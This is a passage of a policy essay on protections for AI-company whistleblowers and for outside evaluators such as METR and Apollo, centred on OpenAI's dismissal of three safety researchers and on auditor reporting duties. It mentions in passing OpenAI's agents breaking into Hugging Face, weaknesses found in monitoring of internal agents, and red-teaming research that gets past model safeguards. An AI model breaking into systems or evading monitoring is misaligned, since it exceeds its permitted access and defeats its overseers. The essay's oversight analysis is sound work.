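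The recipient of a report needs enough technical knowledge to understand it and enough power to act on it. In its guide to good whistleblower law, AIWI says that having an agency that can act on reports is as important as the protections themselves. The Senate bill would let an engineer write to any member of Congress or any regulator, but wouldn't make any of them responsible for investigating. A report about a model's hidden abilities could therefore go to an official who has never tested a model.

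Deadlines help an employee know when a reporting channel has failed. Under the European directive, a company must acknowledge a report within seven days and explain what it has done within three months of acknowledging it. SB 53 requires large developers to update the employee every month and to pass reports to their directors every quarter. The Senate bill doesn't require anyone to answer a whistleblower.

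Many American employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where the public and other employees may never learn what happened. All three federal proposals would let AI whistleblowers go to court instead. States have trouble making this change because federal law favours arbitration. In 2023, a federal appeals court blocked California's attempt to restrict forced arbitration.

The Senate bill would also make secrecy agreements unenforceable against someone who makes a protected report. But an employee who doesn't know this may read the agreement and stay quiet. The SEC has a stronger rule, which forbids companies from impeding people who want to contact the agency, whether or not anyone was deterred. Gitau and colleagues want a version of that rule for AI, so that a company could be penalized for the contract itself. Such a rule would have directly covered OpenAI's exit agreements.

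Equity is harder to protect than salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. For an engineer kept out of work for a year by retaliation, the bill's double back pay would come to about $1.1 million if "back pay" includes equity. If a court counts only cash, it would come to about $557,000, which just replaces a normal year's pay. The engineer might win more as other damages, but courts have sometimes treated unvested equity as too speculative to compensate. One added sentence in the bill could settle whether back pay includes equity.

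Many AI researchers have visas that depend on their employer, so some could lose their right to live in the United States if they were fired for making a report. The bill doesn't mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose work permission for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. They also want the law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, as California law already does for some labour complaints.

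### What companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy lets staff report through an anonymous hotline and states that they may contact government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has been campaigning for the others to publish theirs.

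Anthropic also included non-disparagement terms in some agreements with departing staff, but said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year, the company promised not to use such terms in ways that discourage employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the change | Press reports about its exit agreements | Public questions about its own agreements |
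| Agreements not to criticise | Released most former staff in 2024 | Promised that they would not block safety concerns |
| Anonymous reporting | A hotline for concerns generally | A channel for breaches of its scaling policy |

Stelling and colleagues rated OpenAI's safety framework much lower than Anthropic's for speak-up culture. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI put its promises in a separate policy. Neither company has publicly accepted the last request in the "Right to Warn" letter, to let employees publish confidential information if everything else failed.

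An employer's promise to protect employees who report problems may cover conduct that the law doesn't, and an internal report can get a problem fixed faster than a complaint to the government. But the company usually writes the policy, investigates the report and decides whether it broke its own promise. If it publishes the policy, applicants can at least compare it with other companies' policies before they take a job.

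### Employers' case for limits

AI companies have good reasons to worry about what employees disclose. A training method may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a description of a security flaw could help someone steal a model. Researchers may also write less frankly about possible dangers if a colleague could send any draft to a newspaper.

The trade-secret problem is easier to solve when employees report to a government office. LawAI argues that a designated hotline would help companies too, because officials could handle sensitive information securely and keep it from rivals. Wilson and colleagues also think well-designed protections can avoid violating trade secrets. But officials sometimes leak, and foreign spies would want a database of AI companies' weaknesses, so the office would need much better security than an ordinary complaints line.

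Federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer in the example, who suspects a danger but not a violation, would not be covered. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers without protecting disclosures to competitors or journalists.

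Employers can also argue that "danger" is too vague. Researchers at a frontier developer often disagree about risk, and a manager may fear being unable to dismiss anyone who loses an argument. SB 53's numerical threshold and the Senate bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" offer companies some reassurance. But the older test already excludes vague or remote fears, and none of these laws stops an employer from dismissing someone for a reason unrelated to their report.

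Secrecy and security are good reasons to limit whom employees tell and which files they take, but much weaker reasons to limit which dangers they may report. A confidential warning about a risk to 40 people reveals no more to competitors than one about a risk to 60.

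## May an employee speak freely to an outside evaluator?

None of the main American whistleblower laws lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell about a problem. METR's staff have workspace at Anthropic and permission to ask questions, but the law doesn't clearly protect an Anthropic employee who answers too freely. This gap became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

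### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang helped to run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

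OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust that its work depends on. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say publicly what the information was or who had received it.

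The researchers replied in posts on social media and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They published the letter on 8 October. Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working on commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which he wrote with Korbak and Wang, says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

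Wang's case seems to have little to do with evaluators. She says OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove that access when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

On 22 October, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal, an encrypted messaging app, unapproved, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises the *Journal*'s report.

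An employer can reasonably worry about disappearing messages, because nobody can later check what an employee shared. They are also a common privacy precaution. The report is therefore stronger evidence for OpenAI's complaint about procedure than for any suggestion that secrets leaked.

### What outsiders can and cannot settle

OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, two of whom had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. It is less clear how much their contacts with evaluators contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR in its comments to *Fortune*. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the complaint. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that METR declined to comment.

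The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI's policies are clear. The company says they are, while the letter calls the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and says staff were developing policies "in real time". Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule about secrets but no clear rule about what to tell an investigator it has invited in. Outsiders would need to see the policies and the messages to judge. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish them, but it could show them to an independent lawyer who would publish a conclusion.

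The researchers also deny leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site that had reported concerns about whether anyone could monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

The chilling effect they warn of could occur even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who don't know which messages crossed the line may stop sending any. The letter asks OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. NPR reports that an OpenAI research leader told staff the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

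The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. It hasn't done so, and in November it signed METR as one of four evaluators, though on narrower terms than Sam Altman had promised. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

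### Why the law protects a report to the government but not to METR

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said in a statement that Nolan quotes that California protects employees who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who disclose it to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would cover a disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation, but added that this didn't make the dismissals right.

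Whistleblower statutes may not protect an employee who speaks to an outside evaluator. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects a report to a manager or to "another employee" with authority to investigate, and an embedded evaluator is not an employee, however much access they have. Federal courts have read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two internal auditors whom Boeing had fired for giving information to a Seattle newspaper. The court held that the Act protects reports only to the recipients it lists. Those recipients include a person "working for the employer" who can investigate misconduct. A lawyer might argue that this describes a hired auditor, but an employee would be taking a big risk by relying on that argument.

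Whether a disclosure is protected can depend on who hears it. In the week of the dismissals, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. An OpenAI engineer who reasonably believed the company had broken the law would have had legal protection for telling the attorney general's office, but not for telling METR. If the engineer had told both, OpenAI might have dismissed them for the conversation with METR and argued that it would have done so even without the report to the attorney general.

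Bullock thinks disclosures to private groups "probably shouldn't be" protected. The statement gives no reasons, but there are several possible ones. Anyone can found an AI safety organisation, including people friendly with a competitor. Officials who leak trade secrets can face criminal penalties, while a private group may not even have signed a confidentiality agreement. A company also needs to decide which outsiders see its most valuable work, or its confidentiality policy would have little effect. Finally, an employee who suspects wrongdoing can already report it elsewhere.

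These are good reasons not to protect reports to every group that studies AI safety, but they are weaker for reports to an evaluator the company has already given access under a contract that requires confidentiality.

### What evaluators lose when staff are cautious

Nolan writes that METR and Redwood Research had six days inside OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators with so little time depend heavily on someone who can tell them which logs matter. An employee who is afraid of saying too much can answer every question truthfully and still not warn the investigators that they have been looking at the wrong system for two of their six days.

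Candour also matters for claims that evaluators haven't tested. After METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring over the summer, OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting the live system. METR said it had not evaluated that claim, EconoTimes reports. An engineer who worked on the patches would know whether they were finished and which had caused problems. If that engineer felt free to talk, METR could learn this in five minutes instead of spending several weeks on new attacks on the system.

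Two weeks before the dismissals, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators asked for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". But the letter's condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators, not the employees who speak to them.

In the United States, officers and directors of listed companies, and people acting under their direction, break the law if they mislead or coerce the outside auditor. An accountant who withholds bad news from the auditor on the boss's orders is therefore in more danger than one who reveals it. No similar rule protects evaluators of AI companies.

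### Should an accredited auditor be a protected recipient?

Lawmakers could add accredited auditors to the list of people employees may report concerns to. An auditor would often be more useful to the employee than an official, because the auditor understands the technology, already has the security clearance to see the evidence, and can quickly check a claim against the company's records. Confidential information would also spread less, because the auditor already has access to the company. Accreditation would answer the objection that anyone can call themselves a safety organisation.

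There are precedents in British and EU law. Britain's whistleblower law lists "prescribed persons" to whom workers can take particular kinds of concern. Most are regulators, but the list also includes a charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children. The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, and mentions auditors as an option. A developer with staff in Europe could probably appoint its evaluator this way now, and reports to the evaluator would then count as internal reports.

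Companies could respond to such protection by keeping evaluators out. Anthropic and OpenAI are not required to host METR, and a company's lawyers may advise against inviting in someone to whom any employee can legally reveal anything. This risk is the best argument for waiting until audits are compulsory, or at least for limiting the protection to safety matters. No accreditation for frontier auditors exists yet, so a law passed today would have to name particular evaluators or protect reports to any evaluator the company has engaged.

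An employee may also take a risk to inform an auditor who can't act, because the auditor has signed a strict secrecy agreement and has no duty to tell anyone else. Employees should therefore remain free to report to the government as well.

A narrow rule seems best, one that would bar an employer from punishing an employee for giving truthful safety information, through a secure channel, to an evaluator the company has engaged. It would have covered Korbak's conversations with METR if they were as he describes them. It would probably not have covered Balesni's work with other organisations on industry commitments, or chats on an app that the company hadn't approved. It would not have affected Wang's case.

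### Apollo's attestation rule

Under its agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo Research can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms it in writing) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement.

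Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the system for monitoring OpenAI's internal agents was off for a week in November. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If the gap is there, Apollo has its own evidence and doesn't need OpenAI's confirmation, though OpenAI can still ask it to redact confidential details. If Apollo can't get the records, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the system was off. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that the company declined and that its own conclusion about internal use is therefore weaker, but it presumably can't report what the engineer said.

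The rule has sensible purposes. Engineers misremember dates, and some repeat gossip, so an evaluator should look for confirmation before publishing. OpenAI also has a reasonable interest in keeping casual remarks from becoming public findings.

But asking for an attestation can expose the source. If only three people knew that the monitor was off, OpenAI can infer from Apollo's request that one of them talked. Employees who understand this and remember October may keep quiet. Apollo can reduce the danger by going to the records first, and by asking for attestations on a long list of routine points so that the sensitive one doesn't stand out. Neither helps much with a fact that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's spoken order to ignore an alarm. Employees' testimony is most valuable for such facts, but Apollo also depends most on OpenAI's consent to get it.

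Financial auditors also ask executives for written statements, including one that the company has given them all the relevant records, but refusing has harsher consequences. Under American standards, an executive's refusal to sign limits the audit so badly that the auditor can't give a clean opinion, and the auditor will ordinarily give no opinion or withdraw. Apollo could adopt part of this by announcing in advance that it will treat any claim as unsupported if OpenAI refuses an attestation that matters to that claim. Readers would then know how to interpret a refusal, and OpenAI would have a reason to avoid one.

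### Protecting the evaluators

Evaluators need protection too, because a company that dislikes a finding can expel or sue them. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to punish embedded evaluators for choosing reasonable methods, discovering information or drawing unflattering conclusions. It also asks for secrecy agreements limited in scope and redactions that end after a set time. These are requests, so they protect an evaluator only to the extent that its contract includes them.

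Outside researchers who test a public model usually have no contract with the developer beyond the standard terms of service, which often forbid things a tester needs to do, such as getting past the safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of lawsuits and account suspensions was discouraging such research. They proposed that developers offer a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbour, promising not to suspend the researcher's account. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, the paper suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, or that suspended users could get a fair appeal.

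A promise not to sue doesn't ensure that anyone reads the researcher's report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computer security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report software flaws. It recommends standard report forms, disclosure programmes with legal protection at each developer, and a centre to pass reports on to everyone affected. The centre would help because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on several others, and the person who finds it may not know whom to tell.

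Both proposals leave the company plenty of power, since it writes the promise and may dispute whether a tester acted in good faith. They also protect only outsiders. A developer could offer its own staff a similar promise, which would probably be the quickest way to clear up the confusion at OpenAI. It could name the evaluators staff may talk to, provide an approved messaging system, list the few subjects that are off limits, and promise not to punish honest answers about anything else. If the company suspected a breach, the board's safety committee, rather than managers the employee may have criticised, could investigate.

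### When must an auditor go to the regulator?

An auditor who learns of serious wrongdoing has to decide whether to report it outside the company. In the United States, section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has governed that decision for financial auditors since 1995. The table shows how this reporting duty works and how lawmakers might adapt it.

| Step | Auditor of a US listed company | A similar rule for AI |
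|---|---|---|
| What starts the process? | Information that an illegal act may have occurred, even a small one | Information that the developer may have broken a safety law, or a safety framework that the law requires it to follow |
| Who hears first? | Management and the audit committee, unless the matter is clearly trivial | The head of safety and the board's safety committee |
| When does the auditor report formally to the board? | When the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has taken proper action, and this would probably change the audit opinion or make the auditor resign | When the breach could contribute to serious harm, nobody has taken proper action, and this would change the auditor's conclusion |
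| Who tells the government? | The board, within one business day | The board, by the same deadline |
| What if the board doesn't? | The auditor sends its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day | The auditor sends its own report to the responsible agency |

An auditor may resign instead of waiting, but must still send the report to the SEC. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report contains.

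Suppose an engineer at a Californian developer tells an auditor on a Monday that staff released a model without a biology test that the company's framework requires. By Wednesday the auditor has found the release records, which contain no such test, and has told the head of safety and the board's safety committee. The auditor can then rely on the records without mentioning the engineer. The company might run the test at once, withdraw the model, or show that the framework allowed an exception.

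If it has done none of these after two weeks, the auditor reports formally to the whole board. The board then has one business day to inform the state's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, and to send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor sends its own report to the attorney general the following day.

Two weeks would be far too long if customers were already getting instructions for a weapon. The 72-hour limits in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would help in that case, but not with a slower problem such as a skipped test. Another model is British law, which requires bank auditors to report certain serious matters directly to regulators, without having to wait for the board. That would be better when the directors are part of the problem.

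The American duty has produced few reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted only about 30 in the rule's first seven years, a period that includes Enron and WorldCom. Some companies probably fixed problems to avoid a report, successes which the count doesn't include. But before reporting, the auditor has to decide that the act was material and the response inadequate, and an auditor that wants to keep its client can nearly always find a reason to give management more time. An AI rule would need a fixed deadline for the company's response and someone to check afterwards whether auditors had applied it.

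The auditor's duty to report could also make employees and managers more guarded. An engineer may be willing to tell METR about a sloppy test but not to start a government investigation of a colleague. Managers may bring lawyers to every interview. Limiting the duty to serious breaches would help, as would telling staff in advance which subjects the auditor must report.

False alarms are more likely in AI than in accounting because auditors have fewer settled rules for judging a breach. The order of the steps gives the company a chance to correct a misunderstanding before any official hears of it. The agency that receives the auditor's report would need the same expertise and security as an office for whistleblowers.
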